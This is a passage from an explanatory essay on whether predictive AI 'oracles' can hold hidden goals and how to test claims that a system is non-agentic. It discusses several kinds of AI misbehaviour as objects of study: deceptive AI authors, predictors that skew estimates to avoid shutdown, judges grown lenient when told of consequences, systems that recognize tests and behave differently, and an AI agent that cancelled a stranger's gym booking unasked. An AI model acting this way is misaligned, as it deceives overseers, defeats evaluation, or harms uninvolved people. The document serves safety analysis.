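| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C · R | Proof, given the definitions and a finite C |
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proof, given the model of the world |
| R is small for realistic harms | Structural argument |
| C is small | Argument from the absence of a training signal |
| The trained Predictor approaches the ideal posterior | Assumption |
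| The ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail | Assumption to check for each deployment |

The paper also offers a simpler result that doesn't need the claim about C. If the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, and the ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor becomes safe in the limit. This doesn't guarantee safety if developers stop training before then. The definition of danger also calculates the chance of H from the ideal posterior, so a hazard that the posterior doesn't recognize doesn't count. If Christiano's inhabitants controlled the posterior, the theorem could classify a harmful Predictor as safe.

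Bengio and colleagues say nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one narrow band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. Sampling random networks won't help much with the bands that matter most, because a random network almost never predicts well. The paper suggests borrowing methods that statistical physicists use to estimate how common rare states are.

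### When the network already models agents

The argument from training data suggests a reason why C · R might not be small. A con artist needs only one intention to make 10,000 false statements that all support the same story, whereas the chatbot calculation treats 10,000 misjudgments as 10,000 separate accidents. This objection is an extrapolation from the paper's definitions, not a published criticism.

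A predictor trained on human text probably learns one compact model of how con artists work, since that takes less space than a separate model for each con artist in the data. A small change to the network might then let this model determine the predictor's answers about harm. The predictor would estimate risks as a con artist would describe them, and all 10,000 errors would come from that one change.

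If 1 in 10,000 of the otherwise accurate networks in a band had this connection, the dangerous fraction would be 10⁻⁴, however many separate errors the harm required. If random networks that happen to predict well usually contain models of agents, then R is already large. If training creates these models instead, then C may be large. That increase would not be accidental, since training builds models of agents because they improve predictions.

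This objection's weak point is that a network can contain a model of a con artist without using it to answer questions about harm. Wrong answers about harm also raise the loss, and Bengio and colleagues require training to include enough of the relevant questions. The effect on the total loss may be tiny, though. If 1 percent of training questions are about harm, and the network gets 1 in 1,000 of those badly wrong, adding 5 to the loss each time, its average loss rises by 0.00005, or one part in 2,000 in a band where the loss is about 0.1. Training would still push against the errors when those questions came up, but developers wouldn't notice the errors from the total loss.

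Bengio and colleagues consider inner optimizers and argue that the cause of the predictor's errors doesn't matter, because the errors would have to form the same rare pattern whether they came from an inner optimizer or an ordinary failure of approximation. This doesn't answer the objection, because a pattern that is rare among all possible sets of answers can still be common among networks in which a single mechanism produces it.

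Bengio and colleagues' other replies are stronger. A dangerous Predictor would have to stay accurate on other questions and keep its answers about harm consistent with its answers to paraphrased and related questions, which would be hard under unlimited questioning. If the Predictor can express its reasoning in words, any agent inside it should also show up in the Explainer's proposed explanations, because training penalizes explanations that don't support the answer. The protection depends on how many of the relevant questions training includes. Bengio and colleagues accept that an optimizer in the network's parameters could still give generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

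They propose comparing Predictors with nearly equal losses to see whether quantities that affect training, such as gradients or curvature, predict which ones belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group. If so, C may be large.

A small experiment could test the objection more directly. Researchers could train many predictors to the same loss, some on text full of strategic people and some on text with very few, then make small random changes to each network and count how often a change caused coordinated underestimates of harm. If this happened a thousand times more often in the first group, researchers would have to account for it when estimating C or R. If it was equally rare in both groups, the objection would be much weaker.

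### Goals in models with only pre-training

If prediction alone produces goals, they should be present before post-training begins. Tice and colleagues tested models at that stage, but they told the models to play an AI character, so any goals that appeared could be the character's rather than the predictor's own. Wu and colleagues studied when GPT-2 and Pythia compute things, not whether they favour any outcome, so those results don't settle the question either.

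A better test would look for the same bias in text by different writers, as with the car dealer's and the buyer's letters. If a pre-trained network had an aim that required its computer to stay on, its probabilities should be skewed in an engineer's memo recommending a shutdown, a journalist's article supporting one and a manual explaining how to do it. Researchers could take real passages of each kind that weren't in the training text and compare the network's loss on them with its loss on similar passages about switching off other equipment, such as a pump. They would also have to match the two sets for how rare such passages were in the training text, since rarity alone could explain a higher loss on the passages about the network's own computer.

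## Asking about plans and agents

A predictor with no goals of its own can still return an agent's plan if someone asks for one. How agentic the answer is depends on the wording of the request.

Suppose a charity wants to open a clinic in a town whose council has twice refused permission. The charity could describe its own plan to the predictor and ask, "Is this plan likely to work?" The predictor then estimates the probability that the council would approve the clinic if the charity carried out the plan. It has to model the councillors, who are agents, but its output is a number such as 35 percent, and the plan came from the charity. (If the staff asked about a thousand plans and kept the one with the highest number, they would be running Karnofsky's loop by hand.)

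If the charity asks, "What would an expert do?", the predictor estimates how likely an experienced campaigner would be to take each possible action. That estimate depends on the campaigner's aims, and the answer describes a plan that someone else would follow. If a fifth of such campaigners would look for an embarrassing story about the council's chairman, an accurate answer includes that tactic. The charity could then use it, even though the predictor only described it.

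What happens when the charity says "Write the best plan" depends on the system. Karnofsky's program would score the available actions and print the winner. A model trained on human approval would write the sort of plan that raters liked. A purely predictive model would continue the text, and most documents that claim to contain the best plan are mediocre. Hubinger and colleagues ran into this while writing *Conditioning Predictive Models*, their 2023 study of how to use predictors safely. They gave GPT-3.5 the title of a paper that claimed to solve the whole problem of aligning AI, and the model wrote that there was no single solution. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from a named research group, it wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The model knew no more about the problem the second time, but it was predicting a different document. (It had been through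 post-training, so this isn't a pure case of prediction.)

Finally, the charity could paste in a campaigner's private notes and write, "Continue this expert's notes." The predictor infers what kind of person wrote them and samples what that person might write next. The request states no goal, so the continuation takes its goal from the notes, along with the writer's scruples or lack of them. If the last line mentions that a councillor has gambling debts, the continuation may be a draft offer to pay them.

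### When the likeliest author is an AI

To get more than a mediocre answer from a predictive model, a user can describe an outstanding document and have the model predict its contents. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model then has to infer who could have written it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer.

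An illustration with invented numbers shows how quickly the likely author can change. Suppose AIs write 30 percent of the documents on some subject and are five times as likely as people to reach the requested quality. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an AI wrote a document of that quality is

(0.3 × 5) / (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1) = 1.5 / 2.2 ≈ 0.68

If a tenth of those AIs are deceptive, meaning they write to manipulate their readers, the predictor has about a 7 percent chance of imitating a deceptive AI. For a harder request, which AIs are 50 times as likely as humans to meet, the AI share rises to 96 percent and the chance of imitating a deceptive AI to nearly 10 percent. The proportion of deceptive AIs may rise too, because an AI that wants to manipulate people has a reason to publish what they are looking for.

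This can happen even if no deceptive superintelligence wrote any of the training text, because the predictor only needs to recognize that such a system could exist and might have written the document. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to write what a malign superintelligence would write. That researcher's advice would be untrustworthy even though the researcher has only human abilities.

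A predictor may also come to treat its own output as the work of an AI. In one test, GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and credited it to an AI writer at the end. When it had to name the author at the top of the article instead, it answered "Sophia". Post-training may have inclined it to describe itself as an AI, but the change is also what one would expect if it treated the finished article as evidence about the author.

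The 30 percent in the illustration is close to the current figure for English web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI had generated or edited text on about 24 percent of crawlable pages in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 32.8 percent for English-only pages, but 6.1 percent on .edu sites and 5.8 percent on .gov sites. It has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. If the illustration used the .edu share instead of 30 percent and kept its other numbers, the chance of an AI author would be 25 percent and the chance of a deceptive one would be 2.5 percent.

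These figures include pages that a person wrote and an AI only revised. The other two numbers in the illustration aren't based on measurements, and most of today's AI-written pages probably contain what some person asked for. The 7 percent therefore isn't an estimate of the present danger.

### Asking for a safer author

Asking for a document by a human is not a reliable remedy, because a prompt can only specify what the document looks like, such as whose name is on it, and a deceptive AI can put a human's name on its work.

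Suppose 2,200 documents reach the requested quality: 700 by people, 1,350 by honest AIs and 150 by deceptive AIs. All the documents by people and deceptive AIs carry a human name, as do 40 percent of those by honest AIs. If the prompt specifies a human name, 1,390 documents remain: 700 by people, 540 by honest AIs and 150 by deceptive AIs. The share written by AIs falls from 68 to 50 percent, but the share written by deceptive AIs rises from 7 to 11 percent, because specifying a human name removes only documents by honest AIs.

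Developers could label all training text with its source and date, as LawZero's contextualization would, and let users specify those labels. Labels are harder to fake than a name in the text, but the predictor may still assign some probability to a label being wrong.

Another option is to describe a world in which AI is less likely to have been built. Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts about a disaster that destroys chip factories, or even a nuclear war that some AI safety researchers survive. But each added detail makes the description less probable, which is a problem if the predictor gives some probability to a powerful deceptive AI already existing. Such an AI could fake almost any evidence, so its existence could explain even a very improbable description.

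Suppose the predictor assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that a deceptive AI exists and would fake the evidence described. If the description otherwise had a 1 in 100 chance of being true, the predictor would assign about a 1 percent chance that the deceptive AI produced the evidence. If the description had a one in a million chance, that figure would be 99 percent. An ambitious request is improbable even before anyone adds safety conditions, so fewer conditions can be added before deception becomes the more likely explanation.

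Asking for an older document helps because a predictor should assign a very low probability to a deceptive superintelligence having existed in, for example, 2010. Developers could train the model only on text from before that year, but it would have no information about later discoveries. They could instead include later text in the training data and ask for a document from 2010. This could work for an ordinary paper, but if they asked for a 2010 paper containing a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the model would have evidence that no such paper had appeared. It might treat the document as fiction, or as a sign that somebody had tampered with the record.

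Developers could also try to remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model would learn never to predict an AI author. This would require a very good filter, because any AI-written text left in the data would be evidence to the model that an author can be an AI. Visokay and colleagues found that AI detectors miss some text that is entirely AI-generated and flag some that is mostly human. Even a perfect filter wouldn't remove text that an AI had manipulated a person into writing.

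The simplest remedy is to ask for less impressive work. If a competent person could easily have written the requested document, the predictor is unlikely to attribute it to an AI. Hubinger and colleagues add that it's never worth asking for better work than the model can produce, since this makes an AI author more likely without improving the answer. They suggest trying increasingly ambitious prompts and stopping when the answers stop improving. They don't expect any of these remedies to work for results beyond the reach of every conceivable human society, because asking for such results practically specifies an AI author.

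Breaking an ambitious task into modest requests only partly gets around this limit. The requests have to run separately, because feeding one answer into the next gives the predictor improbable input, such as a year's research that appeared overnight. The total risk also grows with each request. If each has a 7 percent chance of returning an answer from a deceptive author, 15 independent requests have about a two in three chance of returning at least one. The total risk is lower if the answers are correlated, for example because the predictor already puts the probability that deceptive AIs exist near 0 or 1 and only the people asking are uncertain.

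Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, has since become less worried about a related danger, that training on prediction alone produces an agent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he puts the risk from it at 1 to 5 percent, down from 5 to 10 percent, because predictive training has kept producing predictors as models have grown. He says the main problem of this sort in practice has been models adopting misaligned personas.

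This shift doesn't remove the problem of AI authors, which arises even when the network is a perfect predictor. Developers of ordinary assistants tell the model that it is an AI and have it predict what that AI says, so they aren't trying to avoid AI authors. Hubinger and colleagues called this "highly unsafe" in 2023, because the predicted AI might not be safe. Companies have instead tried to influence which AI the model predicts. One way to do this is to add documents about well-behaved AI to training, as Tice and colleagues did.

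### Plans that need an agent

An honest author who doesn't want to manipulate anyone may still recommend something that acts as an agent. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) makes this argument with a story. Someone asks a language model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. When asked for a better way, it supplies a short script. The script prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs all the code.

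The model in the story has no goals and keeps no memory between calls. It suggests the script because it has learned to give good answers, and trying many ideas at once is a good way to get paperclips. But the script puts a goal in every prompt it sends, and running it starts a process that pursues that goal. The person in the story reads the script and doesn't run it. Veedrac imagines that if they had, it might have crashed or placed some unwanted orders, or it might have grown into a large, coordinated system as later calls to the model identified missing pieces and added them.

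The final stage of this story is speculative, since many pieces of unsupervised code would have to work. The first stage is much more plausible, and a simple calculation shows why good advice often involves an agent. Suppose all five steps of the clinic plan must succeed, and each has an 80 percent chance. A fixed list of instructions then works 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent of the time. If the charity hires someone who can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, each step works 96 percent of the time and the whole plan 82 percent. An honest predictor would rate the second plan much higher. It would do the same if the charity used an AI agent instead, although a simple estimate of success leaves out whatever else that agent might do.

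One reader of the essay objected that most highly optimized outputs are harmless. A very precise measurement of a piece of wood, for example, is only a number on paper. Veedrac replied that the measurement is safe because there are so few ways to give it, but that the shortest program that would get the measurement taken could be dangerous, because the program could do this in many different ways. This supports restricting an oracle to narrow answers, even if the rest of the essay is wrong.

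Another reader objected to separating planning from acting, since anyone carrying out a plan has to keep thinking along the way. Veedrac answered that the model in the story produces its steps as they are needed, and that suggesting a good next step still differs from taking it. The distinction is real but helps little once a program takes every step the model suggests. A system's lack of goals is therefore weak evidence about what its plans will do. Someone has to examine the plan itself, including any people or programs it would put in charge.

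### Factual questions only

LawZero's design avoids part of this problem because the Predictor returns probabilities, not scripts or plans. Fornasiere and colleagues still expect to restrict access to it. They are optimistic that a public version may be safe if users can ask questions only in factual phrasing and cannot ask how agents behave.

The first limit avoids much of the problem of AI authors. To estimate whether a compound lowers blood pressure, the Predictor doesn't have to model who would write an outstanding paper about it. AI-written pages still affect the answer, but only as testimony, like the flat-Earth posts. If users could ask what a source would say, the Predictor would again have to model the author. Bengio and colleagues also point out that the answer would show only what a human would say.

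Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the second limit with a question about what an expert chemist would "factually" do in the user's position to make LSD. The question is phrased as a factual one, but answering it requires the Predictor to work out a plan by modelling someone who could devise one. Another copy of the system would screen out such questions and any others whose answers seemed likely to cause serious harm.

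Under these limits, the charity couldn't ask the Predictor to write a plan, continue the campaigner's notes or say what an expert would do. It is less clear whether the charity could ask if its own plan would work, because the answer depends on how the councillors would vote. Fornasiere and colleagues don't say how the second limit applies here. Their examples of useful questions include whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions, which also depends on how people behave, in this case drivers and companies.

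If the limit covers every question whose answer depends on what people do, it excludes most of economics and law and a good deal of medicine. An engineering firm might hardly be affected, but a government department could no longer ask most of its questions. If the limit covers only questions that directly ask what someone would do, those subjects remain available. But the charity could then describe ten threatening letters addressed to the chairman and ask which would be most likely to get the clinic approved. The screening copy would have to detect the harm in that question, since the ban on asking about agents would no longer exclude it.

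Neither reading prevents a patient user from assembling a plan out of factual answers. If a procedure has 20 steps with 10 options at each, and the user can judge each step separately, 200 questions are enough to find the best version. Many of those questions could look harmless, such as whether a solvent dissolves a certain salt. A screen that checks one question at a time may pass all 200, so it would need a record of what each user had already asked. The record wouldn't help if the user spread the questions over several accounts.

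The limits apply only to the public version. LawZero also wants to use the system as a guardrail for AI agents, which requires estimating the consequences of those agents' actions. Developers therefore have to keep the system's ability to answer questions about agents and control who can use it.

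## Testing a claim that a system is non-agentic

A predictor that answers questions about agents has to describe their goals and plans accurately, so goals in its text are no evidence that it has any of its own. A tester has to find out whether the predictor's answers depend partly on the effects of those answers.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) based their definition in *Discovering Agents* on the idea that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is a 90 percent chance that cheese is on the right, so the mouse heads right. If experimenters cut that chance to 10 percent and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, it heads left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

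Whether a system is an agent depends on what one counts as part of it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on in cold weather, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise treat the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the trained network, which is fixed.

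Language models complicate this test because a fixed network can still respond to a change in consequences that its prompt describes. A tester can therefore apply the criterion in two ways, by changing what the prompt says about consequences and by asking whether training would have produced a different network if the consequences had been different. By the second test, pre-training on a fixed body of text counts as non-agentic and reinforcement learning on approval doesn't, because only reinforcement learning depends on the effects of the model's answers. But if one counts the people who wrote the training text as part of the process, even pre-training looks more agentic. If threats never worked, people would write fewer of them, and so would a predictor trained on their writing. Anyone who calls a predictor non-agentic should specify whether the claim covers only the trained network, or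 also its training and the writing of its training text.

### Scoring behaviour against a proposed goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned a related idea into a number. On their account, a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it pursues some goal helps to predict what it does. For a single decision and a proposed goal U, the score is

MEG(U) = max over β of E[ ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n) ]

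where s is what the system observes, d is the action it takes, n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The term π_β(d | s) is the probability that an imaginary pursuer of U would take the same action. It is proportional to exp(β · U), so a pursuer with β = 0 acts at random and one with a very large β almost always picks the best action. The name, maximum entropy goal-directedness, refers to the fact that this pursuer is as random as its success rate allows.

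Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 percent of the time. Let U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which gives an imaginary mouse that also succeeds 80 percent of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

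A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time, so its score for the goal of finding cheese is zero. But if it goes left because that side is warmer, a tester who proposed the goal "be on the left" would find a score of 0.69. The measure only covers goals that somebody thinks to propose. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

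The measure can also find goals too easily. Any system with fixed behaviour is perfectly goal-directed towards behaving that way, so a language model's score for producing its own text would mean very little. The goals proposed for an oracle therefore have to concern things its answers affect, such as a bank run or the oracle's own continued use. One of the paper's theorems shows that if a system can affect next year only through what happens tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's events is at least as high as its score for next year's, provided the tester considers every possible goal about tomorrow. This means the tester doesn't have to wait a year. However, MacDermott and colleagues have only run the calculation on small grid worlds, and they say it may be intractable for larger problems.

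### Measurements on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured whether models make full use of their abilities to achieve a goal that the prompt gives them. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Testing a model on each part of a task separately gives an estimate of how well it would do if it fully used its abilities. If random choices would build a 15 cm tower and full use of the model's abilities would build an 18 cm one, a model that builds a 17.1 cm tower scores 0.7.

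"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on several tasks with simulated blocks, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure each block as often as it liked with an inaccurate ruler. Most models scored below 1 for goal-directedness, where 1 means fully using their capabilities to achieve the goal. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once and built a worse arrangement than it could have. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

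A low score on this test is not evidence that a system is non-agentic. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model may be trading off the stated goal against other goals from its training, such as finishing quickly. The test measures directedness towards the goal in the prompt, while the safety claim for an oracle is about goals that are not in the prompt. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well be more persistent.

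A later experiment, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), came closer to looking for an unrequested goal. GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way across a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. In some grids, the model needed a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs.

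The system might collect keys because that is its goal, or out of a habit learned from stories and games in which people usually need the keys they find. Putting the key behind an obstacle would help distinguish the two, because a system with the goal should find a way round it.

### Before and after post-training

Those experiments used finished models. To find out what prediction alone produces, researchers have to test a base model, which has only been through pre-training. Several studies from 2026 compare base models with their finished versions.

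*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) gave models from two families real software bugs to fix. After a failed test, the base models made a valid new edit 32 and 28 percent of the time, compared with 64 and 57 percent for the post-trained models. Adjusting to obstacles in this way distinguishes goal-like behaviour from talk of goals, and the base models already did it some of the time. The two groups ran in different scaffolds, though, which may account for part of the difference.

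*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the components that make Llama-3.1-8B agree with an opinion stated in the prompt were already present in the base model. Post-training strengthened the components that carry the stated opinion and left those that retrieve the answer almost unchanged. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the internal direction that corresponds to the Assistant character in two post-trained models to their base versions. The base models then tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people, and the direction's association with being an AI seems to come mostly from post-training. Both results fit the proposal by Marks and colleagues that post-training selects and refines a character the network could already produce.

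Post-training can also make a model worse at matching frequencies, the ability an oracle needs most. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to give random answers in stated proportions, then measured how far the results were from those proportions. (A model that should say "heads" half the time and says it 90 percent of the time is off by 0.4.) OLMo-2's average distance rose from 0.236 before post-training to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after successive stages. Base models in three other families also did better than their finished versions, but were still unreliable. Losing this ability isn't the same as acquiring a goal, but a developer who tests only the base model can't assume the result holds for the product.

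None of these studies shows that a base model favours the same outcome in the world regardless of which character it simulates. They show the weaker result that prediction provides many of the mechanisms needed for goal-like behaviour.

### Same evidence, different consequences

A more direct test applies the causal criterion to the predictor's answers. Suppose a city gives a predictor a bridge's inspection records and asks how likely the bridge is to need closing within a year. The tester then changes only a sentence about what the answer will cause.

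The consequence must not affect the bridge. If the stated consequence of a high estimate were repairs, an honest predictor should lower its estimate. Switching off the predictor meets this requirement. The table gives invented answers from three predictors.

| Sentence added to the records | Ignores consequences | Reacts to wording | Avoids shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| An irrelevant sentence of the same length | 30% | 27% | 30% |
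| A high answer will get the predictor switched off | 30% | 24% | 15% |
| A low answer will get the predictor switched off | 30% | 24% | 45% |

The second and third predictors fail because their estimates depend on something other than the evidence. But only the third predictor's estimates change direction when the consequence does, as the mouse changes direction when the cheese moves. The second predictor is unreliable, and a developer should fix it, but its answers aren't evidence of a goal.

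Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, ran an experiment of this kind on three models that judge whether other models' responses are safe. Each judge assessed the same 1,520 responses under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. In one condition, the researchers mentioned no consequences. In the other three, they told the judge that low scores would get the model being judged retrained, that low scores would get it shut down, or that high scores would get it deployed to millions of users.

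The judges became more lenient when the prompt mentioned consequences. In the largest shift, a version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1 percent of subtly harmful responses as unsafe when the prompt mentioned no consequences, and 23.3 percent when it said high scores would lead to deployment. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges were more lenient or didn't change. The researchers searched the DeepSeek model's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments for any mention of the consequences and found none, so reading the reasoning wouldn't have revealed the problem.

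Gupta and colleagues predicted that the prospect of deployment would make judges stricter, but it made them more lenient. The researchers suspect a trained habit of avoiding conflict. That may be right, but a judge that favoured the other model would also be lenient in all three conditions, because a high score helps that model in each. However, when assessing subtly harmful responses, all three judges reacted less to the threat of shutdown than to the threat of retraining, which is hard to reconcile with a goal of protecting the other model. It would help to settle the question to add a condition in which high scores led to shutdown, and another with an irrelevant sentence, which none of the four existing conditions included.

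*Propensity Inference* (2026) tests 23 models while varying 12 features of a situation, including whether an action would work, whether anyone oversees it, and how rich the filler text is. Comparing the effects of filler and consequences gives some idea of how much a model reacts to any change at all.

### Coherence and one-sided errors

The tester can next check whether answers to related questions are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a check that the probability of one event, multiplied by the probability of a second event given the first, equals the probability of both. If a predictor gives a 50 percent chance that a bridge will close, and a 60 percent chance that the city will run a ferry if the bridge closes, it should give a 30 percent chance that both will happen. If it answers 20 percent, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

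*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures how incoherent a predictor's probabilities are by the profit a trader could make from them. If a predictor gives a 40 percent chance that a bridge will close and a 70 percent chance that it will stay open, a trader can sell it a $1 bet on each outcome at those prices, collecting $1.10 and paying out $1 whatever happens. The paper finds that such incoherence is common and often sizable when language models answer stock-market questions.

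Since ordinary error causes so much incoherence, failing this check is only weak evidence of a goal. A predictor that was coherent on most subjects and incoherent mainly on questions about its own shutdown would be more worrying. Passing doesn't rule out a goal either, because a predictor could understate a danger in every related answer. The check is still useful because a biased predictor can pass only by extending the bias to many more questions, which gives the tester more chances to notice it.

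To look for that bias, the tester collects questions with known answers and records whether each of the predictor's errors is too high or too low. Suppose a predictor makes 20 large errors when estimating the chance that companies will switch off various AI systems. If it has no bias, each error is equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance that 18 or more are too low is about 1 in 5,000. The cause could still be innocent, such as training text full of company press releases promising long-term support. Errors in the same direction about other software would suggest that the press releases are the cause, while errors only about systems like the predictor itself would be harder to attribute to an innocent cause.

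### Looking inside the network

Behaviour alone can mislead a tester about what a system is doing. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, on their model's internal activity as it crossed a grid. The probes recovered a rough map with the positions of the model and its destination, along with several planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so a move that looks aimless on the real grid may be sensible on the model's inaccurate one.

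However, finding a representation of shutdown doesn't show that the predictor has a goal, since any predictor that answers questions about shutdowns must represent them somehow. The predictor would fail at this step if a representation of its own shutdown affected its estimate for the bridge. The tester could suppress that representation and ask again. If the estimate rose from 15 percent back to 30, that would be strong evidence that the prospect of shutdown had lowered it. If the estimate didn't change, the tester might have suppressed the wrong representation.

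### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose a predictor passes 300 independent tests in a row. If it fails on a fraction p of queries, its chance of passing them all is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.01, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. A system with a failure rate just under that limit would give nearly 10,000 bad answers to a million queries. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

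The tests must also be independent and resemble the queries people will ask. If the 300 tests are 30 questions, each phrased ten ways, and the system always treats paraphrases alike, they count as only 30 tests, and the upper limit rises to 9.5 percent.

Failures that occur together are harder still to rule out. Two predictors might each fail on one query in 10,000. The first makes its errors at random, and a user who double-checks important answers will catch most of them. The second is accurate until somebody proposes to replace it, and then gives wrong answers to every question that bears on the decision. Each has a 97 percent chance of passing 300 randomly chosen tests. Because the average failure rate can't distinguish them, the tester has to create situations in which a goal would change the system's answers and ask many related questions in each.

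### Systems that recognize tests

Such artificial situations may look like tests. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

Suppose a system recognizes 90 percent of tests and passes all of those, but fails 5 percent of the rest. In a set of 300, about 30 tests will go unrecognized, so the system has a 21 percent chance of passing all 300. If it recognized none of them, that chance would be about 1 in 5 million. The calculation that gave the 1 percent limit assumes that the system treats tests and real queries alike, and running more recognizable tests cannot check that assumption.

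A system can behave differently in tests without having a hidden goal. A text predictor may have learned that AI characters behave well when someone is obviously examining them. It may also behave worse in a test than in real use if the test scenario resembles the opening of a dramatic story, as Kutasov and colleagues suspect happened with Claude.

LawZero's Predictor is easier to test because it keeps no memory between questions. A tester can record real queries and replay them exactly, so that nothing in the input distinguishes the test from normal use. This works for queries whose answers are now known, but not for emergencies that haven't happened yet, and adding a sentence about consequences may reveal the test. Searching the network's activity for signs that it distinguishes tests from real queries would help, as would checking whether its answers change when researchers suppress that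 activity.

### What would count against LawZero's claim

Bengio and colleagues don't present consequence invariance as a practical test of a finished system, but their safety bound is easier to challenge. To test the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare in every loss band, they suggest training many Predictors from independent random starting points and having adversarial testers search narrow bands, especially those where training tends to end.

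A search that found nothing would show much less, because here each trained Predictor counts as only one test. If none of 20 Predictors were dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million training runs.

The testers would also need a way to recognize a dangerous Predictor. The formal definition relies on the ideal posterior, which nobody can compute, so they would have to use cases with known answers. They should also fix the permitted level of risk before the search. A stricter level classifies more Predictors as dangerous, so a developer who could loosen it afterwards could explain away almost any result.

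The safety case can also fail when the Predictor is perfectly honest, because the guardrail checks answers one at a time and many acceptable answers might together cause unacceptable harm. Suppose the guardrail permits any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.001. If the effects add up, 1,000 such answers could increase the log-odds by almost 1, which would raise a 1 percent chance of harm to about 2.7 percent. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume, for each deployment, that the total stays within the limit. A tester who found a sequence of permitted answers that exceeded the limit would refute the safety case for that deployment without finding any goal in the Predictor.

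## Connecting the predictor to people and software

A deployed system can have a goal even if the predictor inside it has none, because the code around the predictor can supply one, as Tallinn's master program did. Lu and Bengio recount an ABC News story about an Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the place of the first person on the waiting list, which moved its user up to third. He hadn't told it to remove anyone, and it couldn't reverse the cancellation when he asked.

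### A loop that turns forecasts into actions

That agent ran on Claude, a model with extensive post-training. A pure predictor could do the same thing inside a loop like this one:

```
history = [goal]
repeat until the goal is achieved or time runs out:
    for each action a in propose(history):
        score(a) = predict("the goal will be achieved", given a and history)
    best = the action with the highest score
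    result = execute(best)
    add best and result to history
```

Suppose the goal is to move the user up the list today. `propose` returns three actions, and the predictor gives each a probability of success: 5 percent for asking the gym, 30 percent for waiting until someone drops out, and 95 percent for cancelling the reservation at the front. All three estimates may be accurate. The program cancels the reservation because 95 is the highest number and nothing in its code accounts for the other members. If the booking software rejects the request, the rejection goes into `history`, the predictor lowers its estimate for that action, and the program tries something else.

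The whole loop passes Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, since it would act differently if its actions had different effects. The predictor only answers questions about the gym, and its training doesn't reward it when the user moves up. If the program had only displayed the scores, as Karnofsky's tool would, the user could have read the third option and rejected it.

Most working agents use a simpler loop. A language model writes the next command, ordinary code runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt. The choice between actions happens inside the network, so reading the code reveals much less about the system's goals.

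### From text predictor to working agent

GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, was a pre-trained network with a program that sampled text from it. Sampling could produce a character's next move, but training hadn't selected the network for the effects of its words, and its output was only text on a screen.

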